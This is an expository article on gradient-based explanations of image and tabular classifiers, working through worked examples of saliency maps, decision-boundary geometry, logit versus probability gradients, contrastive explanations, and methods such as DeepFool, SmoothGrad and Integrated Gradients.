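# Gradient-Based Explanations of Classifiers: What They Reveal About Decision Boundaries and About Learned Features

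## What is a gradient explanation, and what could it be an explanation of?

A gradient explanation describes a single decision by a machine-learning classifier. For one input, such as a photograph or a loan application, it lists how much a chosen output of the classifier would rise or fall if each part of the input changed slightly. The numbers are derivatives, and one backward pass through a neural network computes them all. Researchers mostly apply the method to image classifiers and draw the list as a picture called a saliency map. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) still count these maps among the widely used forms of explanation in computer vision.

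People have taken these explanations to show three different things: what the classifier is sensitive to at that input, where its decision boundary lies, and which features it has learned. In the simplest classifiers the first two are nearly the same, which may be why researchers often don't distinguish them.

### A classifier with two inputs

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers compute a raw score for every class, the logit, and return the class with the highest one. Take an invented lender whose classifier sees an applicant's income $x_1$ and debt $x_2$, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and computes two logits:

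$$z_{\text{approve}} = 2x_1 - x_2, \qquad z_{\text{refuse}} = -x_1 + 3x_2 - 1.$$

An applicant who earns 40,000 dollars and owes 20,000 is the point $(4, 2)$. The logits there are 6 and 1, so the classifier approves the loan. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and people read these as probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the probability of approval is $e^6/(e^6 + e^1)$, or about 0.993.

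The margin is the logit of one class minus the logit of another, here $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 1$, which is 5 for this applicant. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. For the lender, it is the straight line where the margin is zero.

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of one chosen score with respect to each input coordinate, evaluated at one input. For the approval logit it is $(2, -1)$: another 1,000 dollars of income (0.1 units) raises the logit by 0.2, and another 1,000 dollars of debt lowers it by 0.1. For the margin it is $(3, -4)$. This vector is normal (perpendicular) to the boundary, so the shortest path to the boundary runs directly against it. Its length is 5, so the margin falls by 5 for each unit moved along that path. The applicant therefore reaches the boundary after exactly one unit, at an income of 34,000 dollars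 and a debt of 28,000 dollars.

All of this works neatly because a linear classifier's score has the same gradient at every input. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one input to the next, so computing it at one photograph gives the gradient only for that photograph.

### Where the method came from

*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed explaining a classifier's prediction for a single case by taking the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case. At the time, statisticians could rank input variables by their usefulness over a whole data set, but among classifiers only decision trees had a way to explain individual predictions. The sign of each entry in the gradient shows whether raising that input variable would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows how strongly. The paper's conclusion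 describes the result as showing "how a data point has to be moved to change its predicted label". Later work on neural networks mostly differentiates the logit instead of the probability, and this choice matters for the geometry.

Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary without estimating probabilities, to tell handwritten 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. They fitted a smooth probabilistic model to its answers, computed that model's gradient at each digit, and then moved the digit in equal steps along this initial gradient. For some of the 2s, this added just the strokes that an 8 has and a 2 lacks, and the edited digit changed class. Some of the 8s never became 2s, and the team guessed that these lay deep inside the cluster of other 8s.

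Their larger test came from drug discovery, where chemists want to know whether a compound causes mutations in DNA. The team described each compound by counts of 142 molecular substructures, trained the classifier on 2,000 compounds, and computed gradients for another 4,512. Of ten substructures already known to cause mutations, nine had mostly positive gradients, while five substructures known to counteract mutation had negative ones. The gradients also reflected an exception that a single ranking of variables for the whole data set would have hidden. Epoxides make many compounds mutagenic but leave steroids harmless, and the epoxide gradient was just below zero for nearly all steroids that contain one. This is good evidence that gradients can reflect real chemistry, but the case was favourable because every input variable had a meaning of its own and experts knew what to expect. Baehrens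 and colleagues also stated that a gradient explains the model, which may itself be wrong.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to image networks. Their network had learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and they wanted to rank the pixels of one photograph $I_0$ by their influence on the logit $S_c$ of a class $c$. With a linear score, they reasoned, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but close to $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear one:

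$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

Here $w$ is the input gradient. The saliency map shows its absolute value at each pixel or, in a colour image, the largest absolute value across the colour channels. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the lender's $(2, -1)$ would become $(2, 1)$. A viewer would see that income counts twice as much as debt, but not that debt counts against the applicant.

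Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with large gradients to lie on the object, although the definition does not imply this. To test it, they used the most salient 5 percent of pixels to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the result, and entered the method in a 2013 competition for locating objects. Its error was 46.4 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for the winning method, which, unlike theirs, was trained on object locations. So large gradients do tend to lie on or near the object. It is harder to tell how much the gradients contributed to the score, because the segmentation step filled in parts of the object that the map had missed.

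In the same paper, the team also generated images by starting from a blank image and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the logit of one class, with a penalty on large pixel values. They presented the results as the network's notion of the class, independent of any photograph, and stressed that a saliency map is specific to one image. But both methods use the same derivative, so it is easy to interpret saliency maps in a way that was meant only for the generated images.

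### Sensitivity and the boundary

As a statement about sensitivity, a gradient is correct almost by definition, provided the score is differentiable at the input and the changes are small enough for the linear approximation to be accurate. For example, if the score is $x^2$ and the input is 1, the gradient is 2. For a step of 0.1, the linear approximation gives a rise of 0.2, close to the true rise of 0.21. For a step of 2, it gives a rise of 4, but the true rise is 8.

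*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), which applies neural networks to a problem in topology, notes that the variable to which the output is most sensitive is often not the one the network relies on to get its answers right. In the lender example, if every applicant owed the same amount, debt would still have a gradient of $-1$ but would not help separate one applicant from another. A gradient also describes only one score. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that maps of this kind do not always make clear how the whole set of class probabilities responds to a change in the input, and proposes a matrix that measures this directly.

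The boundary reading is a stronger claim. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) puts it most bluntly, saying that gradients of the output probabilities "literally describe the model's decision boundary" and that the gradient at an input is normal to the boundary there. But hardly any input lies on the boundary. At an ordinary input, the gradient is perpendicular to the surface of inputs with the same score, and this surface may be at quite a different angle from the boundary further away. The reading holds only if the score is constant along the boundary, as the margin between the two tied classes is, and the gradient's direction stays roughly the same from the input to the boundary. The lender's margin meets both conditions everywhere.

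Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients far from the boundary can become too small to be informative. Baehrens and colleagues had already described an extreme case, in which three clusters of points lie side by side and the middle one belongs to a different class from its neighbours. The probability of the middle class peaks at the centre of its cluster, so the gradient there is zero, even though boundaries lie on both sides. Second derivatives recover the axis on which the boundaries lie, but not which direction to move along it, and they don't help either where the probability is completely flat.

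### Three meanings of "feature"

The remaining interpretation is that a gradient shows the features a network has learned. This is ambiguous because "feature" has three meanings in this literature.

The word "feature" can mean a coordinate of the input, such as one pixel or the lender's $x_1$. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) uses the word this way when it describes the plain gradient as the sensitivity of the score to each input feature.

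The word "feature" can also mean a property of the data that correlates with the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, such as one that measures how furry an image is. They call a feature useful if the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ over the data is positive, where the two classes are labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$ and $f$ is scaled to have mean zero. Furriness in this sense exists in the data whether or not any network learns to detect it.

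Finally, "feature" can mean a learned feature, a quantity that a trained network computes internally. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep classifier's last layer before the output as its features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) does much the same, and distinguishes the unit, which belongs to the classifier, from the information in the input that the unit measures. Later research on the internals of networks has added other candidates. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions in activation space, elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations, and components of circuits. A researcher can intervene on each of these inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires only a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally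 relevant to it, and adds that several such structures may represent the same concept.

A gradient explanation has one entry for each input coordinate, which is one sense of "feature", but it may not reveal the features a network has learned. Suppose the lender's approval logit is the sum of two internal units, $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ (income minus debt) and $h_2 = x_1$ (income alone). Another network might compute $2x_1 - x_2$ in a single unit. The two networks have learned different features, yet both have the gradient $(2, -1)$ at every input. In general, when a logit is a weighted sum of internal units, $\sum_k w_k h_k(x)$, its gradient is $\sum_k w_k \nabla h_k(x)$, and the total does not show the separate terms. Methods that study internal features try to recover those terms. A gradient would work as a picture of a learned feature only if one term dominated the sum and the input change that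 most increases that unit's activation looked like what the unit detects.

### Changes that people cannot see

That last condition is hard to meet for image networks. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people see no relevant difference, yet the classifier changes its answer. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which found that such changes also cause errors in networks other than the one they were made for. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a fast way to produce these examples and used them for training. In its general form, adversarial training minimises the average of $\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta, y)$, where $L$ is the loss, $x$ is a training input, $y$ is its correct label and $\delta$ is any small permitted change. This replaces the usual loss on each input with the largest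 loss that such a change could cause. The answers of an adversarially trained network withstand these changes better.

In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) study two-class convolutional networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. They prove that, under some further conditions on size, a single short step along the gradient flips the network's answer with a probability of at least 95 percent. These networks have not been trained on any data, so the gradient is a very good guide to where the answer changes even though there are no learned features for it to depict.

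Ilyas and colleagues argue that ordinary training picks up properties that predict the label well but that people cannot perceive. If so, a gradient that looks like noise to a person may still reflect something a trained network has learned.

What people recognise depends on which inputs occur. Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static, and researchers commonly assume that realistic inputs lie near a low-dimensional set called the data manifold. At any point on the manifold, the tangent space consists of the directions in which a small step stays close to it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) built a set of 1,024-pixel digit images on a manifold of only 10 dimensions. A random direction in pixel space has only about a tenth of its length in the tangent space, since $\sqrt{10/1024} \approx 0.1$, so it points almost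 entirely off the manifold. The input gradient has an entry for each of the 1,024 pixels, and its definition doesn't favour the directions in which real digits vary.

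## When is the gradient perpendicular to the decision boundary?

Whichever score a researcher differentiates, the gradient at an input is perpendicular to the set of inputs that have exactly the same score. This set is the level set through the input. With two input variables it is usually a curve, like a contour line on a map, and with more variables it is a surface. The proof is short. Let $x(t)$ be any smooth path that starts at the input and stays inside the level set. The score $S$ doesn't change along the path, so the chain rule gives

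$$0 = \frac{d}{dt}\,S(x(t)) = \nabla S(x(t)) \cdot x'(t).$$

A dot product of zero means a right angle, so a nonzero gradient is perpendicular to every direction in which such a path can leave the input.

The decision boundary between two classes is the level set on which their margin is zero, so the margin's gradient is normal to the boundary at inputs that lie on it. At other inputs the gradient can point in a different direction. For example, the margin $m = x_2 e^{x_1}$ is positive exactly when $x_2$ is positive, so the boundary is the line $x_2 = 0$, with normal $(0, 1)$. The gradient is $e^{x_1}(x_2, 1)$, which is 45 degrees from the normal at $x_2 = 1$, about 6 degrees from it at $x_2 = 0.1$, and aligned with it only at $x_2 = 0$. The lender's margin is linear, so its level sets are parallel and its gradient is normal to the boundary at every input.

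Ross and colleagues claim that the gradient at the input is normal to the boundary, but this is therefore guaranteed only if the input is on the boundary or the margin is linear. They also differentiate probabilities instead of the margin. With two classes, this doesn't affect whether the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary, because the probability depends only on the margin and so has the same level sets. But it does matter for the three-class data they also use to illustrate their claim.

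### Two logits that rise together

The choice of function can matter even when everything is linear. Suppose a classifier with two classes computes the logits

$$A = 5x_1 + x_2, \qquad B = 5x_1 - x_2.$$

At the input $(1, 1)$ the logits are 6 and 4, so the classifier picks class A. Increasing $x_1$ raises both logits equally, so it cannot affect which is larger. But the gradient of logit $A$ is $(5, 1)$, so a saliency map of it would show $x_1$ as five times as influential as $x_2$. The margin $A - B$ is $2x_2$, and its gradient, $(0, 2)$, is perpendicular to the decision boundary, the line $x_2 = 0$.

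Moving against the margin gradient from $(1, 1)$ reaches the boundary after one unit, at $(1, 0)$. Moving against the logit gradient takes about 5.1 units and reaches the boundary at $(-4, 0)$. Nearly all of that movement is in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the decision. The logit gradient, $(5, 1)$, is 79 degrees from the normal, so it is almost parallel to the boundary.

The vector $(5, 1)$ correctly describes logit $A$, but it is a mistake to read it as a description of the decision, which also depends on $B$. The lender's classifier has a milder form of the same problem. Income has twice the weight of debt in the gradient of its approval logit, $(2, -1)$, but debt has the larger weight in the gradient of the margin, $(3, -4)$.

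With more than two classes, each rival class has its own margin, and the user has to choose one. The usual choice is the rival with the second-highest logit, but its boundary isn't always the nearest. When the logits are linear, the distance to the boundary where two of them tie is the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. If the second-highest class has a margin of 1 and a gradient of length 1, its boundary is one unit away, which is farther than the boundary of a class with a margin of 2 and a gradient of length 4, at half a unit.

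### Probabilities and losses

Differentiating a probability brings in all the other classes at once. Write $f_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability. The logarithm of the softmax is

$$\log p_i = f_i - \log \sum_j e^{f_j}.$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the classes' probabilities. Since $\nabla p_i = p_i \nabla \log p_i$, the result is

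$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j\Big).$$

In the example, the probabilities at $(1, 1)$ are about 0.881 for A and 0.119 for B, so the weighted average of $(5, 1)$ and $(5, -1)$ is $(5, 0.762)$. Subtracting this from $(5, 1)$ removes the large but useless entry for $x_1$ and leaves $(0, 0.238)$, which multiplied by 0.881 gives $(0, 0.21)$. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, make the general point that a variable with the same derivative in every logit has a probability gradient of zero, however large that derivative is.

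However, the gradient shrinks when the classifier is confident. As $p_i$ approaches 1, the weighted average approaches $\nabla f_i$ and cancels it. With two classes the formula reduces to $p_A p_B \nabla m$, where $m$ is the margin. In the example, the entry for $x_2$ is 0.5 on the boundary, 0.21 at $x_2 = 1$ and only 0.00009 at $x_2 = 5$, although the margin gradient is $(0, 2)$ throughout. In exact arithmetic the direction is unchanged, but the size no longer reflects how strongly the variable affects the margin.

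Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, because training adjusts a network based on its probabilities, but they suggest that logits may work better for methods that suffer from vanishing gradients. Their main example of such a method is Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients to weight the activation maps of a late convolutional layer and sums the weighted maps into a coarse heatmap.

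The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$ for the correct class $y$. Its gradient is $-\nabla p_y / p_y$, which is the probability gradient reversed and scaled by $1/p_y$. Lerma and Lucas tried the logarithm of the probability as a third option, and in their example the Grad-CAM heatmaps were barely distinguishable from those for the plain probability. This is expected, because at a single input the two gradients differ only by a positive factor.

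Ross and colleagues trained with a penalty on the gradient of yet another function, the sum of all the classes' log probabilities. With two classes this gradient equals $(p_B - p_A)\nabla m$, which is zero on the boundary. Their penalty can therefore shape a two-class boundary only through inputs on either side of it.

With three or more classes, the probability gradient may fail to be normal to the boundary even at an input that lies on it. Rearranging the formula shows why:

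$$\nabla p_i = p_i \sum_j p_j \nabla (f_i - f_j).$$

The gradient of A's probability is a weighted sum of margin gradients, one for each rival class. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) proves the corresponding result for Grad-CAM heatmaps. On the boundary between A and B, the margin between A and any third class still contributes, in proportion to the third class's probability. If we add to the example a class C whose logit is always 0, then at the input $(0.2, 0)$ A and B each have a probability of 0.42, and C has the remaining 0.16. The gradient of A's probability there is about $(0.33, 0.42)$, which is 38 degrees away from the normal to the boundary. If C's probability were negligible, the two directions would agree.

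### Adding the same function to every logit

In the two-class example, $x_1$ has the coefficient 5 in both logits. Changing this shared coefficient leaves the probabilities the same at every input, but it changes the gradient of logit $A$. If the coefficient is 0, the logits become $x_2$ and $-x_2$, and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. If it is $-5$, the gradient is $(-5, 1)$, as though $x_1$ were strong evidence against class A.

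In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) state that, for any network ending in a softmax, the gradient of any single logit can be changed arbitrarily without changing the network's predictions. Adding an arbitrary function $g(x)$ to every logit multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. All probabilities stay the same, but each logit gradient changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Setting $g = h - f_i$ turns the logit of class $i$ into any chosen function $h$, and setting $h = 0$ makes the saliency map for that class blank at every input. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own" and advise practitioners to avoid tools based on them.

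Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer across all channels, multiplied the sum by 10, and added the result to every logit. This did not change the network's probabilities. But when they used Grad-CAM on the logit to locate a soccer ball in a photograph, the altered network's heatmap highlighted the top-left corner, as did the heatmap for the class "maze". Heatmaps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Although the experiment used Grad-CAM rather than input gradients, the added term depends on the pixels, so it also alters the input gradient of every logit.

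Someone could publish such an altered copy of a network to discredit the original, and a user who compared the two networks' outputs would find no difference. Lerma and Lucas also think something similar could conceivably happen without tampering. The loss has zero derivative with respect to a term common to all logits, so further training would not remove such a term. They don't give an example of a network that acquired one in ordinary training.

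The shift argument counts only against explanations that differentiate a single logit. The function $g$ cancels when one logit is subtracted from another to form a margin. The shift also leaves the probabilities and the loss unchanged, so their gradients stay the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret raise a separate objection to loss gradients. Adding a high-frequency ripple such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes its value by at most 0.001 but can change its derivative by as much as 10. They add that the loss gradient is close to zero on confident inputs, so random noise from training can easily dominate it. These problems are real in practice, but they concern smoothness and size. Unlike the shift, which changes a gradient while leaving the classifier exactly the same, the ripple does change the function slightly.

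If training constrains logit gradients so little, the amount of recognisable structure they have in ordinary networks is still puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what the inputs of each class look like.

### Contrasting one class with the others

A single logit ignores the rival classes, so the obvious remedy is to subtract them. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) does this for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a class score backwards through the network using its own rules instead of plain derivatives. For an image of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary method produced the same map for both classes, marking both animals, while the contrastive map for "zebra" marked only the zebra.

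Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three ways of subtracting. For a target class $t$ among $C$ classes, they are:

| Contrast | What one subtracts from $\nabla f_t$ |
|---|---|
| Mean | the plain average of the other classes' logit gradients |
| Max | the logit gradient of the strongest rival |
| Weighted | $\sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla f_s$, where $\alpha_s = p_s/(1 - p_t)$ |

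Max contrast is the margin gradient against the strongest rival. It ignores every other class, so when two classes lead, their max-contrast maps are the same picture with the signs reversed. Weighted contrast, which Wang and Wang propose, counts each rival according to its probability. They prove that it is equivalent to differentiating the probability. Putting the weights $\alpha_s$ into the softmax formula makes the relation exact:

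$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla f_t - \sum_{s \neq t} \alpha_s \nabla f_s\Big).$$

The two vectors have the same direction, and the factor in front makes the probability gradient vanish. Wang and Wang recommend computing the contrast with a single backward pass from the probability, which brings that factor back. Differentiating the log-odds, $\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, avoids it, because the gradient of the log-odds is exactly the expression in the large brackets.

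Wang and Wang compared the methods on nine convolutional networks, using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They changed every pixel very slightly in the direction given by the sign of each explanation and measured the effect on the correct class. The class's probability and the network's accuracy rose together, but a higher logit did not reliably come with an increase in either. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the experiment with their own code. They first corrected an equation and learned from Wang and Wang that the limit on the change had been three times the printed one. They also found that weighted and max contrast raised probability and accuracy, whereas the plain logit gradient and mean contrast raised the logit.

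Eriksson and colleagues also remark that this outcome is close to inevitable, since a step along the probability gradient is chosen to raise the probability. The experiment is still useful because it shows that in real image networks, with thousands of pixels and 1,000 classes, the direction that raises a logit can be quite different from the direction that changes the decision, as in the two-variable example.

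The next test used photographs of 200 bird species, restricted to images for which the network gave its second choice a probability above 0.1. Eriksson and colleagues drew Grad-CAM heatmaps for each of the top two species, kept the pixels with positive values and blurred the others. Before blurring, the second species had on average 28.8 percent of the two species' combined probability. Keeping the pixels marked in its favour raised this to 46.1 percent with the plain heatmap and 75.9 percent with the weighted contrast. Plain heatmaps for two similar birds both tend to cover the bird, so keeping the marked pixels preserves much of the evidence for each species. This test also measures success by the probability, which favours the method that differentiates it, but the gap is large and blurring is a much coarser edit than a small step along a gradient.

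Both teams found that mean contrast produced nearly the same bird heatmaps as no contrast, which they attributed to dividing by the 199 rival classes. The finding also bears on the shift argument, because mean contrast removes any function that all the logits share. If removing that function hardly alters the map, the 200 logits cannot have shared much. A plausible reason is that the derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits add up to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the final layer's weight vectors, and with random starting weights and 200 classes that average begins close to zero. A large shift like the one in the altered VGG19 may therefore be rare in unaltered networks. The common problem is more likely to be evidence shared by a few similar classes, which subtracting an equal average over all rivals barely removes.

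Contrast matters less when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues used bird images where the second species had a probability below 0.1. When they kept the positive pixels for the top species, its share stayed at about 98 percent with either kind of heatmap. When they kept the negative pixels instead, it fell to 44 percent with the plain heatmap and 35 percent with the contrastive one. They suggest that the gradients of many unlikely classes cancel one another, leaving little to subtract. They still see a use for contrast when the confident answer is wrong and someone wants to compare it with the correct class.

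### Where logits do better

Wang and Wang report that explanations of the logit are better at locating the object, but they say the choice of what to explain depends on the user's purpose. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested this choice on networks where they knew what the explanation should show. They trained the networks on data in which some images carried a trigger pattern and a false label, so that the trigger made the network predict a particular target class. A good explanation of that prediction should mark the trigger. For each explanation, they measured how much of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels covered. They also replaced those pixels with pixels from the clean image and checked whether the network still predicted the target class.

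For gradient methods, neither logits nor probabilities did consistently better on the first measure across three image datasets. Logits did better on the second measure. The differences narrowed as the number of classes grew. Grad-CAM and a related method tended to do better with probabilities. Yang and colleagues then compared weighted contrast with the setting they had chosen for each kind of method. For gradient methods they had chosen logits, which did better than weighted contrast.

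These results are compatible with the bird experiments because the two tests differ in how much evidence the classes share. The trigger raised the logit of the target class and was probably not evidence for any other class, so a contrast had little shared evidence to remove. When a photographed bird could belong to either of two species, most of the visible evidence supports both, and a map of one logit will mark nearly all of it.

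## How much does the gradient at one input say about a boundary some distance away?

Most inputs lie some distance from the boundary, where even the margin's gradient may not be normal to the boundary. How well the gradient at such an input describes the boundary depends on how much the gradient changes between the two.

### Linear regions

In many image networks, the gradient changes only in jumps. These networks consist of ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs $\max(0, z)$. A unit is active if $z$ is positive. As long as the same units stay active, active units output $z$ and the rest output zero, so the whole network is a fixed weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A set of inputs with the same active units is called a linear region. It has flat faces, and crossing one switches a unit on or off.

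Inside a linear region the margin's gradient is constant, so any part of the decision boundary that passes through the region is flat. The gradient usually jumps at a face, where two regions meet. A gradient computed at one input therefore holds throughout that input's linear region, but it doesn't determine the gradient in neighboring regions.

The distance formula for linear classifiers gives a first-order estimate for a network:

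$$\hat d(x) = \frac{|m(x)|}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}.$$

The estimate $\hat d$ is exact if every input within that distance of $x$ belongs to the same linear region. If the region's nearest face is closer than $\hat d$, the boundary can be nearer or farther than the estimate, but no nearer than that face.

### A boundary that the gradient misses

Take a network with two inputs, one ReLU unit and the margin

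$$m = 1 + x_1 - 4\max(0,\; x_2 - 0.5).$$

The unit is active when $x_2$ is above 0.5, so two linear regions meet along the line $x_2 = 0.5$. At the origin the unit is inactive, the margin is 1 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$. This gradient correctly shows that a small change in $x_2$ has no effect on the margin. If used to describe the boundary, however, it implies that $x_2$ is irrelevant and that the boundary is one unit away, at $(-1, 0)$.

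Above the line, however, the margin is $3 + x_1 - 4x_2$. Its gradient is $(1, -4)$, and the boundary in this region is the line $x_1 = 4x_2 - 3$. The boundary point nearest the origin is $(-3/17,\, 12/17)$, or about $(-0.18, 0.71)$, at a distance of $3/\sqrt{17} \approx 0.73$. This is closer than the estimate, and most of the change needed to reach it is in $x_2$. The boundary's normal at that point is 76 degrees from the gradient at the origin.

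The boundary point at $(-1, 0)$ exists, but a gradient can also be normal to the extension of a boundary segment into a region where there is no boundary, as Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2022) point out in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*. This happens in the same network at the input $(-3, 0.6)$, where the margin of $-2.4$ and the gradient of $(1, -4)$ give an estimated distance of 0.58 and an estimated boundary point of $(-2.86, 0.04)$. But this point is below the line $x_2 = 0.5$, where the formula behind the estimate no longer applies, and the margin there is still $-1.86$. The sloping segment of the boundary ends at the corner $(-1, 0.5)$, which is the true nearest boundary point, 2.00 units from the input.

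### Repeating the step

An obvious remedy is to compute the gradient again after each step. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, turned this into an algorithm for finding small changes that alter a network's answer. For two classes, each step is

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \frac{m(x_i)}{\|\nabla m(x_i)\|^2}\,\nabla m(x_i),$$

which moves to the point where the margin would be zero if it were linear. The algorithm repeats this until the predicted class changes. With more classes, it computes the margin and its gradient against every rival, divides one by the length of the other, and moves towards the rival with the smallest estimated distance. At the end it multiplies the total change by 1.02, so that the result lies just across the boundary instead of on it.

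Starting from $(-3, 0.6)$, the first step leads to $(-2.86, 0.04)$. The gradient there is $(1, 0)$, and a second step reaches the real boundary at $(-1, 0.04)$. This point is 2.08 from the start, which is much closer to the true distance of 2.00 than the first estimate of 0.58.

Repeating the step doesn't help when the algorithm starts from the origin. The first step lands on the boundary at $(-1, 0)$, so the algorithm stops without computing a gradient above the line and returns a distance of 1 instead of 0.73. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest change. Its result is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary.

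In experiments, the algorithm usually needed fewer than three steps. For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, the average change it found was 0.0019 times as long as the image, with both treated as vectors of pixel values. On smaller networks, an older method that solves a series of optimisation problems found slightly larger changes and took far longer. For one of these networks, it took more than 50 seconds per image, against 1.1 seconds for the newer algorithm. So a few gradients are enough to find a boundary very close to an ordinary photograph. The small number of steps suggests that the margin is nearly linear along the route the algorithm takes. It is weaker evidence that the first gradient points to the nearest boundary, since the search from the origin also succeeds in one step.

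### How far the gradient can drift

Wang and colleagues give a condition under which the gradient at the input is close to the normal at the nearest boundary point $x'$. Suppose that moving a distance $r$ away from $x$ changes the gradient by at most $\lambda r$, for every $r$ up to some limit that includes $x'$. Then

$$\|\nabla m(x') - \nabla m(x)\| \le \lambda\,\|x' - x\|.$$

The result follows from substituting $x'$ into the assumption. Wang and colleagues state it for a network's saliency map, but the gradient at $x'$ is certain to be normal to the boundary only if the function is the margin.

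The bound can be read as a limit on the angle between the two gradients. If the right-hand side is half the length of the gradient at $x$, the two directions differ by at most 30 degrees. If it is larger than that gradient's length, the bound allows any angle. In the two-region network, the gradient jumps by 4 at a distance of 0.5 from the origin, so $\lambda$ is 8. At the nearest boundary point, the bound is $8 \times 0.73 \approx 5.8$. The actual difference is 4, so the bound holds, but it doesn't limit the angle because the gradient at the origin has length 1. The bound becomes informative when the boundary is close or when the gradients of neighbouring regions are similar.

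### Averaging gradients around an input or along a path

Two popular methods use gradients from more than one input. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times, computes a gradient for each noisy copy and averages them:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[\nabla m(x + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

In a ReLU network, SmoothGrad weights each linear region's gradient by the probability that a noisy copy of the input lands there. At the origin of the two-region network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves $x_2$ above the line about 16 percent of the time, so SmoothGrad gives $(1, -0.63)$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noisy copies almost never cross the line, and the result is $(1, 0)$, the same as the plain gradient. With very wide noise, the result approaches $(1, -2)$. No amount of noise gives the normal $(1,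 -4)$, because at least half of the noisy copies land below the line.

SmoothGrad averages the margin's gradients at noisy copies of the input, which gives the same result as averaging the margins and then differentiating. It is therefore the exact gradient of a blurred margin. For networks with one layer, Wang and colleagues prove a bound on how much the smoothed network's gradient can change between an input and the nearest boundary point, and the bound shrinks as the noise gets wider. The boundary in this result is the smoothed network's, so they regard SmoothGrad as more faithful to the smoothed classifier than to the original.

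Integrated Gradients averages along a straight line instead. The line runs from a baseline $b$, often a black image, to the input $x$, and the method multiplies each averaged entry by the change in that coordinate:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(b + t(x - b)\big)\,dt.$$

Each linear region the line crosses contributes its gradient in proportion to the length of line inside it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions add up to $m(x) - m(b)$. Integrated Gradients therefore divides this difference among the input coordinates rather than measuring sensitivity at $x$.

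The division depends on the baseline. In the two-region network, the points $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have a margin of $-1$, so with either as the baseline the entries for the origin must add up to 2. The line from $(-2, 0)$ to the origin stays in the lower region, and the result is $(2, 0)$. The first half of the line from $(0, 1)$ lies in the upper region, and the result is $(0, 2)$. Changing the baseline from $(-2, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ therefore moves all the credit from the first variable to the second.

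Wang and colleagues found a version of this problem in photographs of dogs. When the baseline image had the same colour as the dog, the background received more of the scores. When the baseline had the opposite colour, more of the dog's pixels received non-zero scores. This happens because the factor $x_i - b_i$ is zero wherever the photograph matches the baseline.

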